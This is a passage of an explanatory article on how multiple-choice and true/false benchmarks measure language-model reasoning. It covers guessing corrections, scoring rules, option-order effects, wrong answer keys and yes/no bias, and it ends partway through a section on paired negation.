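# Multiple-choice and true/false benchmarks as tests of open-ended reasoning in language models, and how free-form answers can be graded

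## What do multiple-choice and true/false benchmarks measure, and why are they used?

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from large amounts of text to write text of their own. Researchers compare them using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Many of the best-known benchmarks are multiple-choice tests, in which the model picks one of several possible answers to each question. In a true/false test, the model labels a single statement true or false. Software can mark either kind in seconds. But users seldom give a model answers to choose from. They ask for an explanation, a piece of code or advice about a decision, so a multiple-choice score helps them only to the extent that models that pick answers well also write good ones without options.

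### One question in three forms

The same school science question can be asked in all three formats. The multiple-choice and free-form versions here follow an example in Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025), *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, and the true/false version is a simple rewording.

| Format | What the model sees | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
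| Multiple choice | Heat, light and sound are all forms of what? (A) fuel (B) energy (C) matter (D) electricity | B |
| True/false | Heat, light and sound are all forms of energy. | True |
| Free-form | Heat, light and sound are all forms of what? | "Energy", or any wording that means the same |

In a multiple-choice question, the text of the question is called the stem, and the answers to choose from are the options. One option is correct. The others are distractors, which the question writer intends to be wrong but plausible, ideally because they match a common misunderstanding. The answer key is the benchmark's record of which option counts as correct. In a true/false question, the stem is a statement and the options are always "true" and "false". A free-form question has a stem but no options.

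The usual score is accuracy, the percentage of items on which the model's answer matches the answer key. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), which describes a large suite of tests, specifies an exact match with the correct option, so a model gets no credit for sound reasoning that ends in the wrong letter. Random guessing averages 25% with four options and 50% on true/false items, so a score of 50% is well above chance on a four-option test but no better than guessing on a true/false test.

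### From Kansas classrooms to language models

Multiple choice began as a remedy for inconsistent marking. According to Clauser, Clauser and Clauser (2025), in *The History of Educational Measurement*, the American educator Frederick Kelly had written his dissertation on the unreliability of teachers' marks, and he also wanted tests that took less time to give and score. In his Kansas Silent Reading Test of 1915, pupils selected answers instead of writing them. One item told them to circle the name of the fruit with the thinner peel, with apples and oranges as the two options.

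Davidson recounts in *A Short History of Standardised Tests* that Kelly insisted on questions with one wholly right answer. A pupil told to draw a line around the word "cow" got no credit for underlining it. Many educators objected at the time that the new test rewarded memory for isolated facts, whereas essays showed how a pupil connected and organised ideas.

The format spread despite the objection. The US Army's Army Alpha, an intelligence test for recruits in the First World War, consisted mostly of multiple-choice questions, and the army's psychologists reported examining 1,726,966 men. The SAT, the American college admission test, was introduced in 1926 with 315 multiple-choice questions and a time limit of 97 minutes. Scoring by hand was still a bottleneck, and Balepur and colleagues say Benjamin Wood and Reynold Johnson tackled it by designing automatic grading systems with IBM.

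Researchers first tested machines on language with questions borrowed from human exams, and MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), which became the standard benchmark for large language models, did the same. For *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) had students collect 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects from free online sources, including practice questions for the US medical licensing examination. The team decided against testing generated text because they considered it "notoriously difficult to evaluate" and it had no standard metric. When they tested GPT-3, then OpenAI's largest model, they ended each prompt with "Answer:" and counted whichever of the letters A to D the model rated most probable. GPT-3 scored 43.9%, while its three smaller versions scored about 25%, no better than random guessing. The team estimated,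 partly by educated guess, that human experts would score 89.8%.

Models closed most of that distance within three years. GPT-4 scored 86.4% in March 2023, and *MMLU-Pro* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) found that the following year's leading models scored between 86% and 87%, too close together to rank by MMLU score. Benchmark builders responded with harder questions in the same format. GPQA, by Rein and colleagues, consists of 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry that domain experts wrote to be hard to answer with a web search. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), people with or studying for a doctorate in the field scored 65%, while skilled outsiders who spent more than half an hour per question with web access scored 34%. The GPQA Diamond subset keeps the 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most of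 the outsiders got wrong.

Wang and colleagues built MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of 12,032 questions with up to ten options each. They removed 5,886 MMLU questions that more than four of eight small models could answer, added university-level problems, and had GPT-4-Turbo write extra wrong options, which human experts then checked. Some of the added problems were free-form questions with worked solutions or short written answers, which the team converted to multiple choice. The new test separated models more widely than MMLU did, with GPT-4o leading GPT-4-Turbo by nine points instead of one. GPT-4o's 72.6% was the highest score among the more than 50 models tested, and that model is now several generations old.

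Multiple-choice benchmarks remain in use largely because they are cheap to grade. A few lines of code can mark the answers quickly and objectively. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) uses archived right-or-wrong results for 4,272 models and 13,232 MMLU questions, or up to 56 million marks. Paying people to grade that many written answers would have cost too much.

The drawback of multiple choice is its mismatch with ordinary use. Balepur and colleagues found that 71% of the tasks OpenAI reported for GPT-4 were multiple choice, as were 79% of those on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking. They estimate that only about 7% of requests in a collection of real ChatGPT conversations asked the model to evaluate or compare something it had been given. The conversations date from ChatGPT's first year, and habits have surely changed since, but people probably haven't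 started supplying answer options.

### Separating an answer from producing one

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) formally define the difference between the formats in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*. Let Q be a question and A the set of all texts that answer it correctly. A free-form answer R is correct if it belongs to A. For the question about heat and light, A contains "energy", "they are all kinds of energy" and many other wordings, so a program that compares R letter by letter with one stored answer will mark some correct responses wrong.

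A multiple-choice item avoids the difficulty. The writer takes one member of A, call it *a*, adds distractors w₁, …, wₙ from outside A, and shows the model Q with the full list. The response is correct only if it is *a*. This makes marking trivial, but the model now has to distinguish *a* from a few texts outside A instead of producing a member of A, and it can sometimes do that from cues in the options alone.

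A model that could always tell whether a single answer is correct could solve every multiple-choice item by checking the options one at a time. Being able to always pick the right option would not be enough to judge a single answer, because picking works only when one option is guaranteed to be right, and a lone answer may be wrong. If a question has one correct answer, apart from differences in wording, a model that can produce it can also find it in a list. If many different answers are correct, producing one may be very easy ("name an odd number") but not help the model judge someone else's. Picking and producing are therefore different skills, and experiments are needed to find out how closely they correlate in language models.

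The definition also assumes that A has a sharp boundary, as it does for the boiling point of a liquid. The boundary may be less clear for a question like "should this company recall the product?", since informed people can defend different answers and much of an answer's worth lies in the reasons. Open-ended reasoning, which means producing a justified answer or decision without being shown any candidates, covers both kinds of question. The justification matters because the final answer can misrepresent it. In another version of the heat-and-light example from Balepur and colleagues, a model selects "fuel" and then correctly explains that heat, light and sound are forms of energy, but it would simply be marked wrong if graded with an answer key.

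A chain of thought is the reasoning text that a model writes before its final answer. A reasoning model is a model trained to write a long chain of thought. A reference answer is a correct answer written in advance for comparison with free-form answers. A model judge is a language model that grades another model's answers, with or without a reference answer.

Models can also write out a chain of thought before choosing an option, and whether this helps is a clue to what the questions require. Wang and colleagues report that it raised GPT-4o's score on MMLU-Pro by 19%, whereas most models did better on MMLU when they answered directly. They concluded that MMLU mostly tests knowledge and that MMLU-Pro requires deliberate reasoning. That is a fair inference about how models reach their answers, but the score still depends only on the final letter. The team's software searched each response for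 a phrase such as "answer is (C)" and picked an option at random if it found none.

### Construct validity

How well a multiple-choice or true/false score reflects reasoning depends on the test's construct validity, the degree to which it measures the ability it is said to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers needed tests for things they couldn't observe directly, such as personality. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models by splitting a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task that stands in for it, and a metric that scores the task. In GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the correct answer. A benchmark can lack validity because the task represents the phenomenon poorly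 or because the metric scores the task poorly.

Their review started from 46,114 papers at six leading conferences, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search left 2,189. A language model screened out papers that were plainly off the subject, and 29 expert reviewers read the remaining 522 and kept 445, each of which introduced a benchmark or substantially changed one. Reasoning was among the most common things that the benchmarks set out to measure, at 18.5%. Response formats and scoring methods overlap, because many benchmarks use more than one:

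| Feature | Used at least in part | Used exclusively |
|---|---|---|
| Format: free response | 46.4% | 17.8% |
| Format: multiple choice | 40.0% | 18.5% |
| Format: free response of a few words | 38.5% | 13.2% |
| Scoring: exact match | 81.3% | 40.7% |
| Scoring: model judge | 17.1% | 3.1% |
| Scoring: human ratings | 13.0% | 1.8% |

Free response was thus already common by 2024, but exact matching was the main scoring method, which favours questions with short, fixed answers even when no options are given. Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence that their benchmark measured what it was meant to, and 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. Fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Bean and colleagues say that multiple choice is easy to score but open to gaming and rarely resembles real use, while free text is more realistic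 but costs more to evaluate.

The review leaves out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper, and most papers had a single main reviewer. For the 46 papers that went through the process twice, agreement was moderate, at 0.524 on a scale that corrects for chance agreement. The percentages are therefore approximate, though no plausible correction would turn 16% into a majority. Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist and co-author of the paper by Chandak and colleagues, regards benchmarks as fundamentally broken but fixable, and calls them "the mistake that made machine learning" in Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026).

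### Measuring agreement between graders

Free-form answers need graders, and graders disagree. The simplest measure, the percentage of answers on which two graders give the same verdict, can flatter them badly. If 70% of a model's answers are right, a grader that passes everything will agree with the truth 70% of the time without reading a word. Chance-corrected agreement is how often two graders agree beyond what luck would produce. One version is Scott's pi:

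π = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the share of answers on which the graders agree, and Pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Suppose that two graders each pass 90 of 100 answers and give the same verdict on 90. If they passed answers at random at that rate, both would pass an answer with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and both would fail it with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so they would agree 82% of the time by chance. This gives π = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. π is low because the graders often disagreed about which answers should fail. They both passed 85 answers and both failed only 5, so each grader passed half of the ten answers that the other failed.

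Cohen's kappa uses the same formula as Scott's pi but calculates Pₑ from each grader's own pass rate instead of the average of the two. The results are identical if the pass rates are equal. For example, two graders might agree on 60 of 100 answers. If each passes 50, pi and kappa are both 0.20. If one passes 70 and the other 30, pi stays at 0.20 but kappa rises to 0.31, although the graders now differ more in how strict they are. Chandak and colleagues chose pi for this reason. For grades in points instead of pass or fail, researchers often use the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers, not from differences between graders or random error.

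## How much of a score can come from guessing, option order and wrong answer keys?

Part of any multiple-choice score may be luck. A simple way to estimate how much is to suppose that a test-taker knows the answers to a share p of the questions and guesses blindly on the rest. With k options per question, a blind guess is right once in k tries on average, so the expected score S is

S = p + (1 − p)/k

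Solving for p gives

p = (kS − 1)/(k − 1)

A score of 70% therefore means different things on different tests:

| Options per question | Observed score | Share known (p) | Share guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70% | 67% | 3% |
| 4 | 70% | 60% | 10% |
| 2 | 70% | 40% | 30% |

By the same formula, GPT-3's 43.9% on MMLU corresponds to knowing about a quarter of the answers. Adding more options lowers the score expected from guessing, but each added option could also be a second correct answer that the question writer included by mistake.

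The formula gives averages, and on a short test luck can move a model's score some distance from the average. If a model knows 60% of the answers and guesses among four options on the rest, the standard deviation of its score from guessing alone is about 1.9 percentage points on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, compared with 0.2 points on the 14,042 questions in MMLU's test set. Two models that know the same amount could easily score three points apart on GPQA Diamond.

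### Partial knowledge and false beliefs

The formula is misleading when a test-taker knows something about a question but not its answer. Someone who can rule out two of the four options on every question, and guesses between the other two, will score about 50%. The formula then gives p = 33%, although this person knew none of the answers and never guessed blindly. Someone who knows a third of the answers and guesses blindly on the rest would get the same score.

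A model that picks a distractor out of false belief whenever it doesn't know the answer gains no points by luck, so a score of 70% means that it knows 70% of the answers. Language models seem to do this often. Two models that both miss a four-option question and choose at random among the three distractors would agree a third of the time. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of models on two large collections of results, and found that all the pairs in one collection and 97.5% in the other agreed on wrong answers more often than chance. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) cites an agreement rate of 60% for 71 models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same distractor 87% of the time on average. More accurate models also agreed more on errors, so the assumption of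 blind guessing may be least suitable for the models that people most want to compare.

Guesses are also uneven because cues in the options can help a model beat chance without seeing the question, and because some models lean towards "true" or "false" whatever the statement. The corrected score is therefore a rough way to compare a 70% on one test with a score on another. It doesn't help rank models on a single test, because the correction preserves their order.

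### Penalties for wrong answers

Examiners who want to discourage guessing often use negative marking. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs 1/(k − 1), and a blank earns 0. A blind guess then has an expected value of

(1/k) × 1 − ((k − 1)/k) × 1/(k − 1) = 1/k − 1/k = 0

On a four-option question the penalty is a third of a point. A test-taker who can rule out one option and guesses among the other three still expects to gain

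(1/3) × 1 − (2/3) × (1/3) = 1/9

If a test-taker can rule out two options, the expected gain from guessing rises to 1/3. Negative marking therefore removes the average gain from blind guessing but still rewards partial knowledge. A test-taker who wants the most points should leave a question blank only when every option looks equally likely.

Plain accuracy has no such balance. In *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, Ravikumar (2026) notes that a blind guess on MMLU earns 0.25 points on average, while declining to answer earns nothing. A model that declines to answer when it doesn't know will therefore rank below an equally knowledgeable model that guesses, although a patient asking about a drug dose would be better off with the first. Developers who select models by benchmark scores will tend to choose models that guess. Ravikumar also cites an index that penalises wrong answers as heavily as it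 rewards correct ones, on which only three of 36 models scored above zero.

Kalai and colleagues propose a stricter rule that states a confidence threshold t in the prompt. A correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention t, so answering raises the expected score only if the model's chance of being right exceeds t. This is equivalent to giving 0 for an abstention and deducting t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. At t = 0.75 a wrong answer loses three points, whereas ordinary negative marking on four options is equivalent to t = 0.25. Moon (2026) reports in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* that the four frontier models Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more as t rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 all four scored lower than if they had always abstained.

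Moon tried the rule on 12 versions of four small open models, using short-answer questions without options. Telling the models to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91% at t = 0.75. With that instruction in place, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point. Because abstention depended much more on the wording of the instruction than on the stakes set by t, a high abstention rate is weak evidence that a model can detect when it is likely to be wrong.

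### Six alternatives to counting correct answers

*Check The Scoreboard* (August 2026) tested whether scoring rules from education would change how language models rank. The team gave 31 models samples of 1,000 questions from ARC (school science), MMLU and SuperGPQA (285 graduate subjects). The models ranged from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each prompt explained the task and the scoring rule.

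The table shows how closely each scheme's ranking on ARC matched the ranking by plain accuracy. A rank correlation of 1 means an identical order.

| Scheme | What the model does | Points per question | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative marking | Picks an option or abstains | 1 if right, −1/(k − 1) if wrong, 0 for abstaining | 0.94 |
| Confidence-based marking | Picks an option and a confidence level from 1 to 3 | 1, 2 or 3 if right; 0, −2 or −6 if wrong | 0.95 |
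| Elimination | Lists the options it thinks are wrong | Share of distractors on the list, or 0 if the correct option is on it | 0.80 |
| Elimination with a penalty | Lists the options it thinks are wrong | 1/(k − 1) for each distractor, −1 for the correct option | 0.80 |
| Point allocation | Gives each option a probability | More points for more probability on the correct option | 0.86 |
| Answer until correct | Tries again after each wrong answer | (r − 1)/(k − 1), where r options were left before the correct pick | 0.86 |
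| Plain accuracy, reworded prompt | Picks an option | 1 if right, 0 if wrong | 0.93 |

The reworded prompt is the control, because a scoring scheme that changes the rankings no more than a paraphrase does has not been shown to measure anything new. On all three datasets, the two elimination schemes, point allocation and answer-until-correct scoring each changed the rankings more than rewording did.

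Negative marking barely changed the models' rankings. A model that answers every question and gets a share S of them right earns an average of S − (1 − S)/(k − 1) points per question, where k is the number of options. This simplifies to (kS − 1)/(k − 1), which is the p of the guessing formula. Because this average rises with S, negative marking cannot change the order if every question has the same number of options and no model abstains. Most models rarely abstained on ARC and MMLU, so the penalty had little chance to change the order. They abstained more often on the harder SuperGPQA questions.

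Confidence-based marking also left the ranking of the models much the same. Under this scheme, a model can expect the most points by choosing confidence level 2 when it is 67% to 80% sure of its answer, and level 3 when it is more than 80% sure. On ARC and MMLU, most models mainly expressed high confidence, so the scheme could do little to separate them.

Some of the bigger changes may reflect how well models follow instructions more than how well they reason. Llama 3.1 70B picked the right option for 88.5% of the ARC questions, but scored exactly 0 on point allocation and 0.142 on elimination. The paper interprets the Llama models' low elimination rates as reluctance to rule options out, but a zero on point allocation looks more like a failure to produce probabilities in the required form. GLM-4.6 also fell from 14th to 30th on ARC when it had to allocate points. ARC is so easy for these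 models that 11 of them were within 1.3 percentage points of each other on plain accuracy, so small differences were enough to change their order.

Answer-until-correct scoring was often the best predictor of a model's position on LLM Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes. Its advantage over plain accuracy was larger for mathematics and expert questions than for creative writing. The team thinks this is because users like models that can recover from a mistake. To examine this, they had GPT and open models review each first answer on ARC once, without telling them whether it was right. The resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.89 with LLM Arena, compared with 0.86 for answering until correct and 0.79 for plain accuracy. This fits the explanation, though with so few models a difference of 0.07 could partly be chance.

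The scheme can rearrange a ranking considerably. GPT-5.2 was 18th on SuperGPQA by plain accuracy, at 39.3%, and third by answering until correct, at 0.83. The two figures aren't on the same scale, because blind guessing that never repeats a rejected option averages 0.5 given enough tries. Command R7B, a small model from Cohere, scored only 0.166, so it must often have repeated itself, run out of tries or replied in an unusable form. Repeated attempts also raised the median amount of text a model had to read per SuperGPQA question from 1,602 tokens (word fragments) to 45,695.

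The schemes also allow a check for contradictions that plain accuracy would not reveal. If a model picks an option as correct when asked in the ordinary way, it shouldn't eliminate that option when asked to rule out wrong ones, and it should give it the highest probability. Larger models contradicted themselves less than smaller models from the same family, and reasoning models less than versions without reasoning.

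### Sensitivity to option order

A model can change its answer when the correct option moves from B to D, even though the question is the same. Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, gave four models 1,140 MMLU questions and 1,172 ARC questions, rotating the options so that each one appeared in every position. Their "flip rate" is the share of questions on which a model did not pick the same option in every rotation.

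The guessing formula can be used to predict the flip rate. If a model knew a share p of the answers and guessed afresh each time on the rest, it would pick the same option in all four rotations on only one in 64 of the guessed questions, so its flip rate should be close to 1 − p. The table compares this prediction, calculated from each model's accuracy, with the measured rate.

| Model and test | Accuracy | Predicted flip rate | Measured flip rate |
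|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini, MMLU | 81.8% | 24% | 20% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, MMLU | 84.5% | 21% | 23% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MMLU | 74.3% | 34% | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 59.1% | 55% | 55% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, ARC | 95.8% | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, ARC | 94.5% | 7% | 8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, ARC | 89.4% | 14% | 14% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ARC | 77.2% | 30% | 30% |

The surprisingly close match suggests that these models change their answers mostly on questions that they can't answer reliably in any order. It doesn't prove that they guess blindly, because consistently choosing the same wrong answer would lower the flip rate, partial knowledge would raise it, and the two effects could cancel out. The match is looser when Llama reasons before answering, which raises its accuracy on MMLU to 65.6%. The formula predicts a flip rate of 46% at that accuracy, but the measured rate is 53%.

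A model can have a high flip rate without favouring a particular position. Hanna and Feng also measured how much accuracy varied with the position of the correct option. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its answer on more than a fifth of MMLU questions when the options were moved, but the standard deviation of its accuracy across positions was only 0.42 percentage points because the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. Reasoning cut Llama's standard deviation from 5.56 to 0.81 points but left its flip rate almost unchanged.

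This is why option order matters less for ranking models than for claims about individual questions. In *Check The Scoreboard*, the model ranking after shuffling the options on ARC had a correlation of 0.96 with the original ranking, higher than after rewording the prompt. But a researcher who wants to know whether a model can answer a particular question should ask it in several orders. In seven of Hanna and Feng's eight combinations of model and test, accuracy was highest when the model reasoned before each answer and the final answer was a majority vote over all rotations of the options. This took about four times as much computation as asking once. None of their four models was among the leading ones of late 2026, which may well be less affected by option order.

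Some apparent position effects come from the questions themselves. Hanna and Feng found 78 MMLU questions with options such as "all of the above". Such an option was correct in 41 of them, and in 37 of those 41 it was option D. A method that judges each option separately can't handle "all of the above", so it appeared biased against D. Rotating the options can also spoil these questions, since "all of the above" makes no sense at the top of a list.

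### Extracting the chosen option

One of the two main ways to find out which option a model chose is to compare the probabilities it assigns to the letters A to D as the next token, as Hendrycks and colleagues did with GPT-3. This always yields an answer, but not necessarily the one the model would have written. A chatbot may be much more likely to start with "The" or "Let's" than with any letter, and the most probable letter at that point can differ from the one it would have given by the end of the sentence. The method also leaves no room for a chain of thought, so it doesn't suit reasoning models.

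Letter probabilities are also a poor measure of confidence. Moon compared versions of the same models before and after preference training, which steers a model towards replies that raters prefer. On 500 multiple-choice questions, the training widened the gap between the average probability of the chosen letter and accuracy by 9.3 percentage points.

The other way is to let the model write a reply and have software search it for a letter. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, publishes its search pattern for GPQA and MMLU-Pro, which it now lists as legacy evaluations, in *Intelligence Benchmarking*. Such patterns can miss an answer, or the reply may stop before giving one. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) tested 49 model versions on MMLU with a limit of 16 tokens per reply and counted any reply without a readable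 letter as wrong. Most of those replies came from models that ran out of tokens partway through a wordy answer, so the scores depended partly on how briefly a model answered.

How a benchmark scores unreadable replies can greatly affect a weak model's result. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026), a test of what models know about early reading, used a fallback method to recover answers that the normal software couldn't read. About 90% of the models never needed it. For Qwen3-1.7B, however, the software could read only 97 of 137 English replies, of which 52 were correct. The model's score is 53.6% if the unreadable replies are left out and 38.0% if they count as wrong, a difference of more than 15 points for the same replies. After the fallback recovered the missing answers, the score was 48.9%.

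### Wrong answer keys

Even perfect extraction gives the wrong mark when the answer key is wrong. For *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema, Leang and colleagues had experts recheck MMLU questions and produced a corrected set of 5,700, called MMLU-Redux. They estimated that 6.49% of MMLU questions contain an error. In virology, 57% of the questions they analysed did. These figures include unclear questions and options as well as wrong keys, so the share with wrong keys is lower. Still, GPT-5 missed 6.2% of the MMLU questions in *Check The Scoreboard*, which is about the same as the estimated error rate. At that level, it is hard to tell how much of the remaining shortfall comes from the model's ignorance.

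Rechecking thousands of questions by hand is slow, so researchers have started to look for wrong answer keys by finding questions where models disagree with the key. Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder ran 12 models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, on 5,406 MMLU questions. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), all 12 models gave the same answer on 69 questions where the answer key had a different one. MMLU-Redux had already corrected 34 of those keys. Yue and Vance found that 29 of the other 35 were also wrong and left six unresolved. The key was wrong in all 63 resolved cases, and the models' shared answer was right in 61 of them.

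One question was about the effect of importing a Chinese-made entertainment system on US net exports and GDP. In the answer key, both fall. All 12 models answered that net exports would fall and GDP would stay the same. This is the standard answer in economics, because imports are not part of domestic production.

The 63 wrong keys are only 1.2% of the questions tested, but unanimous disagreement misses many others. MMLU-Redux had corrected 85 keys in this set, and the models' answers all differed from the original key on only 34 of those questions, so the method would have missed the other 51, or 60%. Adding the 29 new errors to the 85 gives at least 114 wrong keys, or 2.1% of the questions.

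Agreement between models is also less reliable on other tests, because models share false beliefs. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and Claude models were often confident when they chose the same wrong option on GPQA, and warns against treating agreement between different companies' models as evidence of correctness. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) takes the same view of questions where all its runs rejected the answer key. Its manual check of three suspicious GPQA Diamond questions found independent evidence that one question's key was wrong. Another question was ambiguous, and the third listed the same wrong option twice. When all runs reject a key, there is good reason to recheck it, but someone still has to work out the answer.

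*From Small to Large* (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 audit 612 questions and their answer keys from a medical benchmark without seeing the other models' answers. A second reviewer, instructed to defend the key, upheld 125 of the 136 objections. Dropping those 125 questions raised the score of each of the 12 models tested by two to three points but left their order almost unchanged, apart from separating two DeepSeek models that had been tied. Among the 445 questions on which the four leading models disagreed, the audit found only four wrong keys, along with two outdated ones, 15 questions with an equally defensible alternative and 39 that were ambiguous or otherwise flawed. As a language model, Claude may share the other models' mistakes, so clinicians still need to check its judgments.

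Reference answers to free-form questions can also be wrong. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), physics PhD students reviewed 250 questions, drawn from four benchmarks, for which graders had rejected a model's answer. The students had to decide whether the error came from the benchmark, the grader or the model. Two students independently reviewed 196 of the questions and disagreed on 56.

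## What goes wrong with true/false questions and questions made from templates?

Every question in a true/false or yes/no test has the same two possible answers, so a slight bias toward "no" can affect a model's answer to every question. The model's score will then depend partly on how many of the correct answers are "no".

### Judgement, word and position

Suppose a prompt describes a moral dilemma and ends with "Do you approve? Answer yes or no." A model may reply "no" because it judges the action wrong, because it tends to answer "no" to any question, or because it tends to pick whichever word comes last in the prompt. If it has a settled view, it should switch to "yes" when asked the opposite question, "Do you oppose?" A second "no" suggests one of the two biases, but it doesn't show which, because "no" comes last in both prompts.

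*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) separated these influences using 1.35 million calls to ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models, run in 23 configurations with different amounts of reasoning. The questions came from twenty established moral dilemmas, but the main results use only 18 because some models refused to answer two about a vet. Huang asked whether the model approved or opposed an action, and put "yes" first in half of the prompts and "no" first in the rest.

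For each printing order, let d be the probability that the model endorses the action when "yes" means endorsing it, minus the probability when "no" does. A consistent model has d = 0, one that always answers "yes" has d = 1, and one that always answers "no" has d = −1. If d₁ is the value with "yes" printed first and d₂ the value with "no" first, then

word preference = (d₁ + d₂)/2

position preference = (d₁ − d₂)/2

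The two preferences add up to d₁. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had the largest bias, with d₁ = −0.91, so it answered "no" to nearly everything. Its preference for the word "no" accounted for −0.70 of this (77%), and its preference for the word printed last accounted for −0.21 (23%). With "no" printed first, its d would therefore have been only −0.49.

This test can't distinguish a bias toward the word "yes" from a bias toward affirming whatever the question proposes. Huang therefore also had the models answer with letters, with A meaning "yes" in some prompts and "no" in others. Sonnet 4.5's remaining bias toward affirming was 0.04, too small to distinguish from zero, so nearly all of its original bias came from the words "yes" and "no". GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning had a d₁ of only −0.08 in the ordinary test, but a bias of 0.42 toward affirming when it answered with letters. A bias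 against the word "yes" may have masked this in the ordinary test.

Even that preference depended heavily on wording. When Huang replaced the whole question instead of swapping "approve" for "oppose", Luna's preference for affirming fell to between 0.07 and 0.13, with error margins that included zero. The superficial share of the bias varied too much between models for one overall figure to be useful, but every configuration had at least one measurable bias. The biases were largest on dilemmas where a model was nearly undecided, so a test full of clear-cut questions can make a biased model look consistent.

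Reasoning reduced the largest biases but did not remove all of them. Huang also let the models state their decisions in their own words and had two model judges classify each one. The judges agreed on 99.3% of the answers and never assigned opposite decisions to the same answer. This method avoids the yes/no format but records only which side a model took. Grading the model's reasons would require a rubric.

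### Models differ in which answer they favour

Survey respondents tend to agree with statements regardless of content, which psychologists call acquiescence. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) tested whether five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, do the same, using nine classification tasks on legal texts in English, German and Polish. A neutral prompt offered two labels, such as "valid" and "void". Other prompts asked whether a clause was valid, or whether the model agreed or disagreed that it was valid.

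On the English tasks, switching from the neutral prompt to a plain yes/no question made all five models reject the first label 31% to 203% more often. The German and Polish tasks showed no clear pattern. Braun concludes that in English the models are biased towards answering "no", whether it expresses agreement or disagreement.

The published counts only partly support this conclusion. A model that treats "agree" and "disagree" as opposites should answer "no" to exactly one of the two questions for each text, or 3,394 times in total. GPT-4o answered "no" 3,453 times, but the other four models did so 2,374 to 2,712 times, so they leaned towards "yes" on these two prompts. A better explanation may be that the models became more likely to reject the label in the question, answering "no" to "agree" and "yes" to "disagree". The neutral prompt may also have favoured the label that came first.

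Later evidence suggests that models don't all favor the same answer. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, tested 29 models on questions about words such as "probably" and "might". Fifteen did better when the correct answer was "yes" and 14 when it was "no". This bias generally shrank as models got larger in the Qwen 3 and Gemma families, but not in DeepSeek-R1.

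Whether answers lean toward "yes" or "no" can also depend on how researchers read them. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) used 480 pairs of questions, with one question in each pair asking whether a label applied and the other asking whether it did not. When the researchers read the answers from the probabilities of the first token, the answers were "no" to both questions in 196 pairs and "yes" to both in four. When they used probabilities stated in words, the answers were "yes" to both in 47 pairs and "no" to both in ten. Correcting every model's score by a fixed amount would therefore not work.

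### Scoring a question together with its negation

Paired negation prevents a fixed preference from earning points. Each question comes in two versions with opposite correct answers, and a model gets credit only if it answers both correctly. The effect on some simple strategies is as follows:

| Strategy | Score by item | Score by pair |
|---|---|---|
| Always answer "yes" | 50% | 0% |
| Guess at random | 50% | 25% |
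| Know 40% of the pairs and guess on the rest | 70% | 55% |
| Know every answer | 100% | 100% |

Hasan and colleagues' benchmark has the structure this method needs. A prompt might state that Ana will probably be at a party and ask whether it is true that she might be there. The correct answer is "yes". If the prompt asks whether this is false, the correct answer is "no". Other prompts contain an invalid inference, such as concluding from "might" that something is probable. For those, the correct answer is "no" when the prompt asks whether the conclusion is true and "yes" when it asks whether the conclusion is false.

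The team used a "competence floor", a more lenient score than credit by pair. It is the lower of a model's accuracy on questions where "yes" is correct and its accuracy on questions where "no" is correct. A model that always gives the same answer gets 0, and a random guesser gets 0.5. Only nine of the 29 models scored above 0.5.

The published accuracies also set limits on each model's score by pair. On valid inferences, Gemma 4 31B answered 97.7% of the plain questions and 76.1% of the negated ones correctly. It can't have answered both correctly in more than 76.1% of pairs, and the two error rates leave at least 73.8%. Doing the same for invalid inferences and averaging the two gives the ranges in the last column:

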